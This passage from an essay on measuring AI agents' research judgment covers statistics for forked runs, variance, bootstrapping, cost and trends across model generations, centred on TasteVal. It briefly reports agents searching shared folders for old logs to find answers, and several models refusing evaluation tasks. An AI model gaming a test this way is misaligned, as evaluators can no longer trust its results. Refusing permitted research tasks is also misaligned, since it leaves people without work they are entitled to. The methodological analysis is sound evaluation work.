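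After the fork, each continuation should use new random seeds. Otherwise, several continuations of the same option could repeat the same lucky result. The restored workspace should contain no files from later in the original run, because an agent could find the answer in them. Some of the agents in ARIA's tests searched shared folders for old logs.

Before running full continuations, the evaluator can restore the state a few times and read only the agent's next message. If the agent looks for a missing file or proposes an experiment it has already run, the saved state is incomplete.

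### Choosing where to fork

Forking the invented run before each of experiments 2 to 10, with two options and five continuations each time, would take 1,800 GPU-hours, 45 times as many as the original run. Forking again inside every continuation is even less practical. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that the number of runs then grows as *Kᵀ* for *K* options at each of *T* turns, or 512 runs for two options at nine decisions. Evaluators therefore have to choose a few decisions to fork at.

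*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an automatic rule for choosing where to fork a software agent's run. The rule scores each step by how uncertain the model was about its action, and gives extra weight to actions that change something, so editing a file counts for more than reading one. It forks at the highest-scoring steps, up to four per run by default, and uses random and evenly spaced steps as comparisons. In a research run, the equivalent of editing a file would be starting an experiment.

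However, uncertainty is a poor guide to the mistakes that matter most for research judgment. At hour 16, the agent might have been quite sure about continuing with the schedule because it had not thought of the training data. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* also argues that common measures of uncertainty mostly track how many ways the model could have worded its output, and few existing selection methods account for whether the run is likely to succeed.

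To estimate how good an agent's decisions usually are, the evaluator should draw decision points at random from the full list. To study a particular weakness, the evaluator can use a rule that depends only on the log up to the decision, such as forking wherever three experiments in a row have produced no gain larger than the noise. Such a rule also includes cases where persistence worked, which the evaluator would miss by searching for detours.

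The evaluator should then compare options only within the same fork. *RetraQ* excludes pairs from different forks because a difference between them would also reflect the starting state. Continuations from hour 32 of the invented run would start with the first data filter already in place, so even a poor choice there could end with a better result than a good choice at hour 8. To combine several forks, the evaluator should calculate the effect at each one and average them.

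## How many runs and tasks a result needs

In the forked run, which had five continuations per option, the slower decay ended 0.076 worse on average than the cleaner data. The standard error of this gap, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is about 0.034. A 95% interval for samples this small runs from about −0.01 to 0.17, so the slower decay was probably the worse choice, but five continuations per option are too few to rule out that the two were equally good.

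### Where scores vary

A research agent's score depends on the task, the run, the implementer, the training seed and, in many tests, the judge. The task often matters most. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency ratio between two of TasteVal's reference researchers varied up to ninefold from task to task.

Runs of the same agent on the same task can also end very differently. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on complex tasks with many decision points, which suggests they may vary widely on research tasks too.

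*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines how runs of the same task diverge, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. Some runs set the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable, but the output still varied. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence slightly differently. One run went on to search a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the problem. Over five attempts per task, the strongest of the three models solved 76% of the tasks at least once but only 49% every time.

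Repeating runs averages out variation between runs, including variation in the agent's choices and the training seeds. It doesn't remove consistent errors from an implementer or judge that stays the same throughout. An evaluator who had used only the less reliable of Kanke's two coders could have repeated the runs indefinitely without noticing the problem.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model *T* tasks and *R* runs on each. The task spread is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across tasks, and the run spread is the standard deviation across repeated runs of one task. Then

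Variance of the mean score = (task spread)² / *T* + (run spread)² / (*T* × *R*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With a task spread of 0.8 and a run spread of 0.6, four designs compare as follows.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 6 runs each | 48 | 0.30 |
| 8 tasks, 12 runs each | 96 | 0.29 |
| 16 tasks, 3 runs each | 48 | 0.22 |
| 48 tasks, 1 run each | 48 | 0.14 |

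Doubling the runs on the same eight tasks barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.28 with unlimited runs. Spreading the original 48 runs over more tasks reduces the error from differences between tasks without increasing the error from variation between runs, so adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs.

These spreads are invented, but they are about the right size for TasteVal if the score is the natural logarithm of the compute multiplier. With a standard error of 0.30 on that scale, the 95% interval runs from the estimated multiplier divided by about 1.8 to the estimate times about 1.8. The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.15 to 4.37, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.34.

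*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures consistency between trials with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. In this example it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64.

Using a single implementer adds error that raising *T* or *R* does not reduce. If switching implementers typically moved the score by 0.3, the standard error for 48 runs on eight tasks would rise from 0.30 to 0.42. TasteVal limits this error by giving the human experts the same Coder as the models, so some of the Coder's effect cancels out when the two are compared.

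#### Claims about a fixed set of tasks

The spread between tasks matters only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other tasks. For a claim about how a model does on these eight tasks alone, the first term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.6 / √48 ≈ 0.09.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated sample sizes for this narrower kind of claim. Over ten passes through the 500 issues, their best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 16 × (1.5 / *d*)² passes per agent. That means 9 passes per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. By their account, most papers report results from a single pass.

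*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) did a similar calculation for a single coding task. Detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the tested agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113. Those runs would not show how the models or agents compare on other tasks.

#### Running each condition once

Several of the studies described earlier, including *Into the Unknown* and Kanke's, ran each condition once. This can be reasonable, since 48 tasks with one run each gave the smallest standard error in the table. But it is a problem when there are few tasks, and it also prevents the evaluator from distinguishing variation between runs from variation between tasks.

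*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks in a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. It warns that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison like this reliable. The warning is strongest for anything that all the tasks in a run share, such as the model version the provider served that day, because a test across tasks can't detect variation in something that was the same for all of them. If the runs of different tasks are otherwise independent, the noise in each one shows up in the differences between tasks, and a test over many tasks accounts for it.

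### The two-level bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Jaffe and Sherburn used a two-level version for TasteVal. They drew eight tasks at random from the eight, allowing repeats, then six runs from each chosen task's six, again allowing repeats, and recalculated the compute multiplier from these 48 runs. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

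A random draw of tasks leaves out any given task about 34% of the time and includes it at least twice about 26% of the time. A model's multiplier varies widely between tasks, so the model's average depends heavily on which tasks are drawn. Redrawing the runs changes the average much less.

The errors are also highly correlated across models. If a draw repeats a task on which the experts did badly, every model's multiplier rises, so the trend across models is more certain than any single multiplier. The 95% interval for the doubling time since December 2025 is 1.7 to 5.0 months. This includes uncertainty about when growth sped up, because the program chose the date of the change again in every draw. Fixing the date would have narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months and understated the uncertainty.

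The bootstrap leaves out some uncertainty. Eight tasks are a small sample, and the standard correction for that would widen an interval by about a fifth. The program also kept the expert results fixed. Each task had an average of three experts, so another group might have set a noticeably different baseline, which would have moved most of the multipliers in the same direction.

Missing runs can also bias a score. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn rescored every model on the other seven. The multipliers hardly changed, falling from 2.30 to 2.25 for Opus 5.5 and from 1.72 to 1.68 for Fable 5.1. The check was worth making because *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 agent configurations five times each and found that completion rates varied enough to affect a ranking based only on finished runs.

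Some studies resample only the runs when they bootstrap their intervals. Audran-Reiss and colleagues did this in their experiment on the diversity of ideas, so their intervals apply only to the 22 tasks they used. Two of those tasks accounted for about half of the fall in medals. If the bootstrap had also resampled the tasks, about 12% of the resamples would have included neither of these two, and the intervals would probably have been wider.

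### Checking two choice tests

For a test with right and wrong answers, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on the 92 pairs in TASTE, so the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051 and the interval is roughly 50% to 70%.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and a model that misjudges one proposal can get up to ten pairs wrong. If the pairs carried as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval would be 46% to 74%.

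Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models, and the highest of 19 scores is partly luck. If each model had firm but arbitrary preferences, unrelated to the others', the best score would average about 60%. Real models share many preferences, which makes such a high score less likely by chance. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence that its lead is real, but that improvement was measured on the same 92 pairs.

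The second case is Anthropic's comparison of next steps, in which Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher on 51% of 129 moments and Claude Mythos Preview on 64%, with standard errors of 4.4 and 4.2 points. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the 13-point gap would be √(4.4² + 4.2²) ≈ 6.1 points. The gap would then be about two standard errors, with an interval from 1 to 25 points.

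#### Pairing the items

The two samples were not independent, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Some moments are harder than others for every model, and a paired comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty. The row and column totals in this table match the published percentages, but the four inner numbers are invented.

| | Opus 4.5 beats the researcher | Opus 4.5 does not | Total |
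|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview beats the researcher | 56 | 27 | 83 |
| Mythos Preview does not | 10 | 36 | 46 |
| Total | 66 | 63 | 129 |

The gap comes entirely from the 37 moments where the verdicts differ, 27 in favour of Mythos Preview and 10 in favour of Opus 4.5. The gap's standard error is √(27 + 10 − 17² / 129) / 129, or 4.6 points, so the gap is now 2.9 standard errors. Anthropic's article gives only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Evaluators should publish the result for every item.

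In TasteVal's paired comparison of Opus 4.8 with and without a separate Coder, the interval for the ratio of the two multipliers was 0.69 to 1.67. If the multipliers had come from unrelated sets of tasks, the interval would have been about 0.4 to 3.0. Getting the narrower interval without pairing would take more than five times as many tasks.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. With eight tasks, six runs per task and the spreads used earlier, run noise accounts for only 9% of the variance of a single model's score. If two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.8, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the task spread, and run noise accounts for 32% of the variance of the difference.

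### Decisions from the same run

A study with 48 runs and ten decision points in each has 480 decisions, but not 480 independent pieces of evidence. If the agent in the invented run never thinks of the training data, its choices at hours 16, 20 and 24 all come from that one omission.

The usual correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of decisions per run and *r* is the correlation between decisions in the same run. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the 480 decisions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Splitting the logs into finer steps can't raise this above 160 if *r* stays the same. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole runs, as Jaffe and Sherburn did when they tested how well models predict experimental scores. They also used at most ten experiments per run, but they kept the four tasks fixed, so their intervals apply only to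 those tasks.

The same problem affects most of the small studies described so far. The intervals below treat every observation as independent.

| Result | Sample | Approximate 95% interval | Why the real uncertainty is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 beat the best earlier method in ResearchGym | 1 of 15 attempts | 0–32% | Only five tasks |
| Kanke's agents ranked the judges' favourite experiment first | 38% of 83 sets | 28–48% | Only seven source papers |
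| Gemini 3 Pro chose the authors' next step in both orders | 54 of 80 pairs | 57–78% | Only 19 papers |
| Agents passed every part of *Into the Unknown* | 0 of 135 submissions | 0–3% | Only 15 problems |
| Authors accepted a paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study | 0 of 2 papers | 0–84% | Both agents used the same model |

Repeated attempts on one topic may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues had each agent write three papers on each of 13 topics. The automated reviewer's average score was 0.52 points higher for Claude Code than for Codex. That difference is about 3 standard errors if all 39 papers per agent are independent, but only 1.7 if papers on the same topic are so alike that each topic counts as one observation.

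### What a study costs

Published prices per run differ by a factor of 2,000.

| Kind of run | Cost per run | Cost of 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper written by an agent in ResearchArena | $9 | $430 |
| TasteVal run in which Opus 4.8 also writes the code | $201 | $9,600 |
| TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 choosing the experiments | $282 | $13,500 |
| Paper written by FARS | $1,040 | $50,000 |
| Open-ended safety project run by Anthropic's agents | $18,000 | $864,000 |

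The TasteVal figures include $100 of GPU time. The ResearchArena figure probably excludes GPU time, since Zhang and colleagues report a total cost of only about $1,000 for 117 papers that took 4 to 13 hours each. They also give the FARS figure, which is based on a reported total of $104,000. In the Anthropic project, agents spent a combined 800 hours studying how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Few evaluators could afford to repeat a project of that size even five times.

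The budget has to cover building tasks as well as running them. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and implementing each task, or about $3,600 at the $119 an hour they paid their experts. Two expert runs at $9,123 each bring the cost of a new task to about $21,800. Spreading 48 runs over sixteen tasks instead of eight would therefore cost about $175,000 more, unless the extra tasks already existed.

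For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of runs per task is

*R* = (run spread / task spread) × √(cost of a task / cost of a run)

With the spreads used earlier, the best number of runs per task is 0.75 × √(21,800 / 282) ≈ 6.6, close to TasteVal's six. But TasteVal tested 20 models on the same tasks, and an extra run per task for all of them would cost about $5,600 at the Opus 5.5 price, which lowers the best number to about 1.5. An evaluator who expects to test many models should spend more on tasks and give each model perhaps two runs per task, since the spread between runs can't be estimated from a single run.

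### Saving compute

Shorter budgets may preserve the ranking of models. Jaffe and Sherburn cut off every run at earlier points and recalculated the multipliers. The ranking after 5 GPU-hours correlated at 0.94 with the 40-hour ranking, and from 10 hours onwards the correlation was at least 0.97. If the other costs fell in proportion, a 10-hour run would cost about $70, and $13,500 would pay for 192 runs instead of 48.

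This is weaker evidence for short tests than it seems. The models ranged from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, which is about 85 times as efficient, so even a crude test would rank most of them correctly. The agents had also planned for 40 hours and might have worked differently with ten. A short test also can't show whether an agent would abandon a failing direction at hour 28.

Adaptive sampling puts extra runs where the results vary most. In the forked run, the continuations after the slower decay had a standard deviation of 0.073, compared with 0.019 after the data filter. Eight continuations of the first option and two of the second would have given a standard error of about 0.029 for the difference between them, instead of 0.034 with five of each. The evaluator would need a small pilot to estimate the spreads, and two continuations are barely enough to check a spread. Variation also differs between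 tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, whether the agent cleared the minimum standard was less consistent across repeated runs on an astronomy task than on the others. Extra runs should go to tasks with a large spread, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, because adding runs only where a favoured model did badly would bias the result.

Simulated tasks are practical to repeat many times. Rowstron and Chadha ran 50 attempts per configuration on their materials task, so the average has about a seventh of the run noise of a single attempt.

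An evaluator can also stop a study early if the answer is already clear, but testing the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely. Suppose the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the runs and stops at the first significant result. Two identical models would then appear to differ about 14% of the time. Requiring significance at about the 1.6% level at each of the five checks brings the rate back to 5%. The evaluator has to choose the number of checks before the first run.

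## Comparing model generations

Comparing models released years apart is harder than comparing two models in the same week, because the test usually changes in between. A trend in research judgment is informative only if the tasks, budgets, implementer, judge, scaffold and reasoning effort stay the same, or if the evaluator can correct for what changed.

### How a changed setting can look like progress

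Differences in reasoning effort can substantially distort comparisons between model generations. In TasteVal, going from low to maximum effort more than doubled Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier, which measures compute efficiency relative to human experts. If multipliers double every three months, that difference equals about three and a half months of progress. Effort labels also mean different things at different companies. Jaffe and Sherburn used the highest setting for every reasoning model except GPT-5.2, which they ran at "high".

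Changing the budget can affect two measures in opposite directions. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short, the recent doubling time of the compute multiplier got longer, while the doubling time of the final-score measure fell from 14.6 months with 40 GPU-hours to 10.5 months with 5.

Old models sometimes need a different scaffold because they can't use the new one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unreliable at long sequences of tool calls, so in TasteVal they used a simpler scaffold in which they only had to describe the next experiment. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 each did equally well with both scaffolds. This suggests that the switch didn't create the gap between old and new models, although GPT-4 might have done better or worse with the standard scaffold.

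### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose an evaluator replaces the coding agent that implements experiments. The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to rerun every old model with the new coder, but 48 runs of a single model can cost more than $13,000. A cheaper way is to rerun a few models and use their scores to convert between the old and new scales. In this invented example, the multipliers are relative to human experts who worked with the old coder.

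| Linking model | With the old coder | With the new coder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| C | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.54 |

The new coder makes these models about 1.55 times as efficient, so a new model that scores 4.0 with the new coder would score about 2.6 on the old scale. If the ratios had been 2.5, 1.5 and 1.1, a single conversion would not work, because the new coder would help weak models more than strong ones.

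Replacing a model judge takes less work, because the evaluator can have the new judge regrade the saved logs. The evaluator should regrade all of them. If the new judge is more lenient and grades only the newest models' logs, it could make those models look better.

### Old tasks, retired models and refusals

Tasks become contaminated when models train on them or on their solutions. For example, newer models recognised the held-back discovery in Epoch's InnovationEval. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends preparing for contamination and acknowledging the limits of reused datasets. TasteVal's tasks are private and new, but testing a provider's model still sends their text through that provider's servers.

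An evaluator can check for contamination by adding new tasks. Suppose a new model is four times as efficient as an old one on the original tasks but only twice as efficient on the new ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new tasks could also be less sensitive to improvement. The evaluator can test the second explanation by comparing two older models that could not have seen either set of tasks.

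Tasks also saturate, meaning they become too easy to separate the best models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks in its original measure of AI agents took human contractors eight hours or less, and early 2026 models nearly saturated even an expanded set. Harder tasks can extend the comparison to newer models if some models attempt both the old and new tasks.

Companies eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody can rerun them. TasteVal can keep GPT-4 as a point of comparison because it needs only the scores and GPU-hours from GPT-4's saved runs. For links that require new runs, a model with downloadable weights is safer, since the evaluator can keep a copy.

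Refusals can distort a trend too, because a new model may refuse tasks that older models attempted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two ways of handling this for Claude Fable 5, which handed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, found handoffs on about 8% of its tasks and included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI, another tester, published one score that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

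Counting refusals as failures measures what users get, while leaving them out estimates how well the model performs when it answers. The difference can be large. TasteVal's final-score measure assigns 0.01 to a task on which no run beats the naive baseline, then takes the geometric mean over tasks. Scoring Claude Opus 5.5's one refused task as 0.01 would lower its result from 1.14 to about 0.63. Jaffe and Sherburn instead treated refusals as missing data, and left out Claude Fable 5.0 entirely because it refused most of the tasks.

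### TasteVal's trend

The trend in TasteVal runs from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 5.5 in 2026. TasteVal uses a chain of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0) to put all 20 models on one scale. Jaffe and Sherburn matched each model with the reference closest to it in time, and for this purpose they assigned the experts the release date of Opus 4.8.

Jaffe and Sherburn linked two references using models that scored between 0.05 and 3.0 against both. Suppose that on one task, a model has a multiplier of 2.4 relative to GPT-4 and 0.08 relative to the experts. The experts are then 2.4 ÷ 0.08 = 30 times as efficient as GPT-4. If a second model gives a ratio of 36, the geometric mean of the two ratios is about 33. An old model that is twice as efficient as GPT-4 then gets a multiplier of 2 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.06 relative to the experts.

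The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. The trend uses only the 17 models that were at the frontier when released. Two lines fit much better than one, and the best place to split them is 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2.

Jaffe and Sherburn's median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they changed their method, for example by comparing every model directly with the experts. The evidence for a change of pace depends somewhat on the latest releases. Without the two newest models, 82% of the resampled datasets still showed a break, compared with at least 91% under every other change to the method.

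#### Two stories from the same runs

The performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores how quickly a model reached them, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend. From GPT-5 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 19-fold, while the performance multiplier roughly doubled.

The two measures can diverge because improvements usually get harder to find as a run goes on. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 with every doubling of compute and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours.

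| Model's final score after 40 GPU-hours | GPU-hours the expert needs for that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

The final score rises by 43% from the first row to the last, while the compute multiplier rises eightfold. The compute multiplier can accelerate when final scores follow a steady trend. If scores double every 14.6 months, going from 0.3 to 0.4 takes about six months, but going from 0.9 to 1.0 takes about two. Each step doubles the multiplier in this example.

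Real tasks have less regular curves, so this may explain only part of the acceleration. The evidence that final scores did not accelerate is also weak. The best place to split their trend was the same December date, and although the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), a test with 17 models could easily miss a modest one.

The compute multiplier is the better guide for a lab that wants to know how much experiment time a model would save, while the performance multiplier is better for someone with 40 GPU-hours who wants to know how much a model would improve the result.

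### Better designs, but not better questions

TasteVal gives each model a problem, so neither trend shows whether models are getting better at choosing problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested this in political economy with a benchmark called SnyderBench. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, for proposals on American politics that paired an important causal question with a way to answer it. Each model made 15 attempts after seeing summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

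Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some were language models and others were PhD candidates in American politics. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder. Most frontier models released since have done better. A Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), gives 93% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control create comparable groups.

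Models improved much less at choosing questions. According to the same report, no model released before 2026 beat Snyder more than half the time, and no OpenAI model has done so. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder, and with 19 models tested, one such result could be luck.

The design results probably overstate the models' ability. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods for finding causes have improved since then. Snyder also had to find the data and carry out the studies, while a model could propose a design that would fail in practice. Si and colleagues found that reviewers tend to assume untried ideas will work.

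The question results are hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that there may be no stable standard for a model to meet, or that people value a research question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation works only if graders could recognise the models' proposals, since they did not know who had written them. If every grader had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time, so some graders must have had a shared preference or bias.

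### Rising success on delegated work

Other series track how much research work agents can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

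These figures don't show that the agents' judgment doubled, because an agent can become much better at carrying out well-defined tasks without becoming better at choosing them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* described an agent that could carry out such tasks under human direction.

The mix of tasks can also change. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. People may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide progress. METR had a similar problem in a study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers held back work because they expected AI to speed it up, so the results probably understated the benefit.

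METR's main series uses tasks that people have also attempted. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

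Models made less progress on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long time horizon and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

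### What a doubling means

A doubling time is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero and its units are the same size throughout. The Celsius scale has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Most scales of AI ability have a similar problem.

On SnyderBench, GPT-4's odds of beating Snyder on design were 9 to 91, and GPT-6.2 Astra's were 93 to 7, more than 130 times higher. A modest but consistent advantage can win nearly every comparison, so this doesn't mean Astra is 130 times better at designing studies.

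Time horizons have a true zero, but an extra hour may not mean the same gain in ability at every point on the scale. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every extra minute were an equal gain in ability, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The time people need for a task may instead grow exponentially with its difficulty. Exponential growth in time horizons would then mean steady growth in ability.

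Compute is a better unit for this purpose. An hour on a given GPU is the same amount of compute whichever model uses it, and a lab can work out the value of saving that hour. Jaffe and Sherburn rejected a statistical ability scale because it doesn't measure in units of compute and, in its usual form, old scores change whenever new results are added. They rejected time horizons partly because their own tasks have continuous scores and no natural threshold for success.

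Using compute doesn't fully answer the objection. A multiplier of 2 is "twice the taste" only by definition, and it doesn't show that the model is twice as good at research in any broader sense. It also doesn't mean that the model could do the same work in the same time with half as many GPUs, because a shorter run leaves less opportunity to learn from each result.

The same problem arises when forecasters combine the multiplier with other scales. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The size of an index point depends on the index's statistical model and choice of benchmarks.

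Jaffe and Sherburn put this rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. The estimated chance that better research taste alone would make AI research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models improve as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments, which is not what Hall and Myers found in political economy.

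## Whether the methods measure one thing

TasteVal scores models by the compute they save, TASTE by their agreement with researchers, and other tests by citations or regret. Their similar names don't show that they measure the same ability, or that any of them measures research judgment. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and they use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

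### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that testers have to investigate construct validity whenever no single outcome adequately defines the quality they want to measure. A test that only has to predict exam grades can be checked against those grades, but no single outcome defines anxiety or research judgment. One of the constructs Cronbach and Meehl mention is "ability to plan experiments", which is close to what TasteVal measures.

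In one example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Other evidence favours anxiety, because scores correlate at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims, which a test of ambition should track. If an expected correlation fails to appear, either test may be faulty or the idea of the construct may be wrong, and the correlation alone can't show which.

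Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence shows that a measure is distinct from measures of other traits. They cite a test of social intelligence that failed on both. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

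Different methods of measuring research judgment should rank models similarly, and that ranking should differ from a ranking by coding skill or general ability. Scores should also predict success on real projects. The table below uses invented data to illustrate the first two requirements. Judgment and coding are each measured by full runs and by choice questions, and the table gives the correlations between these four tests across 20 models.

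| | Judgment, choice questions | Coding, full runs | Coding, choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, full runs | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judgment, choice questions | | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Coding, full runs | | | 0.60 |

The two judgment tests correlate at 0.55, which is some convergent evidence, although with 20 models the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.80. Campbell and Fiske would also want this correlation to exceed those between judgment measured by one method and coding measured by the other (0.50 and 0.45), and it barely does. They would then compare it with the correlations between judgment and coding measured by the same method, which are 0.80 and 0.75. These are higher, so a model's score here depends more on the kind of test than on the trait.

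General ability could also account for the 0.55. Suppose each judgment test correlates at 0.70 with an index of general ability. The partial correlation, which removes the index's influence, is

(0.55 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.12

An evaluator who reported only the 0.55 would have missed that the tests have little in common beyond general ability.

#### What happens with real benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, so the two abilities were hard to tell apart. The paper also grouped benchmarks by format, separating multiple-choice questions, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about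 twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Two tests of research judgment could therefore agree because both use model judges.

They also checked whether individual benchmarks measure what they are named for. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, when the text doesn't say. Its accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), perhaps because a model can answer wrongly through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. In contrast, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse harmless requests fitted its own label much better than any of the ability labels. An evaluator could check in the same way whether a test of research taste correlates more strongly with coding tests than with other tests of research taste.

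Few benchmark developers provide this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, 35% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the 78% that defined what they were measuring, nearly half relied on a contested definition. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52). The definition of research taste is also contested, and most tests define it more narrowly than Nanda does.

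### Results that seem to conflict

No published study has put the main tests of research judgment into such a table. Their headline results point in different directions.

| Test | What the model does | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Chooses experiments for a given problem | Measured performance | Claude Opus 5.5 needs less than half the experts' compute |
| TASTE | Picks the better of two safety proposals | Researchers' preferences | Claude Fable 5 scores 60%, against about 77% for researchers |
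| InnovationEval | Invents a training technique | Measured performance | GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 15% of the published method's gains |
| SnyderBench, design | Proposes a way to answer a question | Graders' preferences | Most 2026 frontier models beat a leading scholar |
| SnyderBench, question | Proposes a question to study | Graders' preferences | Most models lose to the same scholar |

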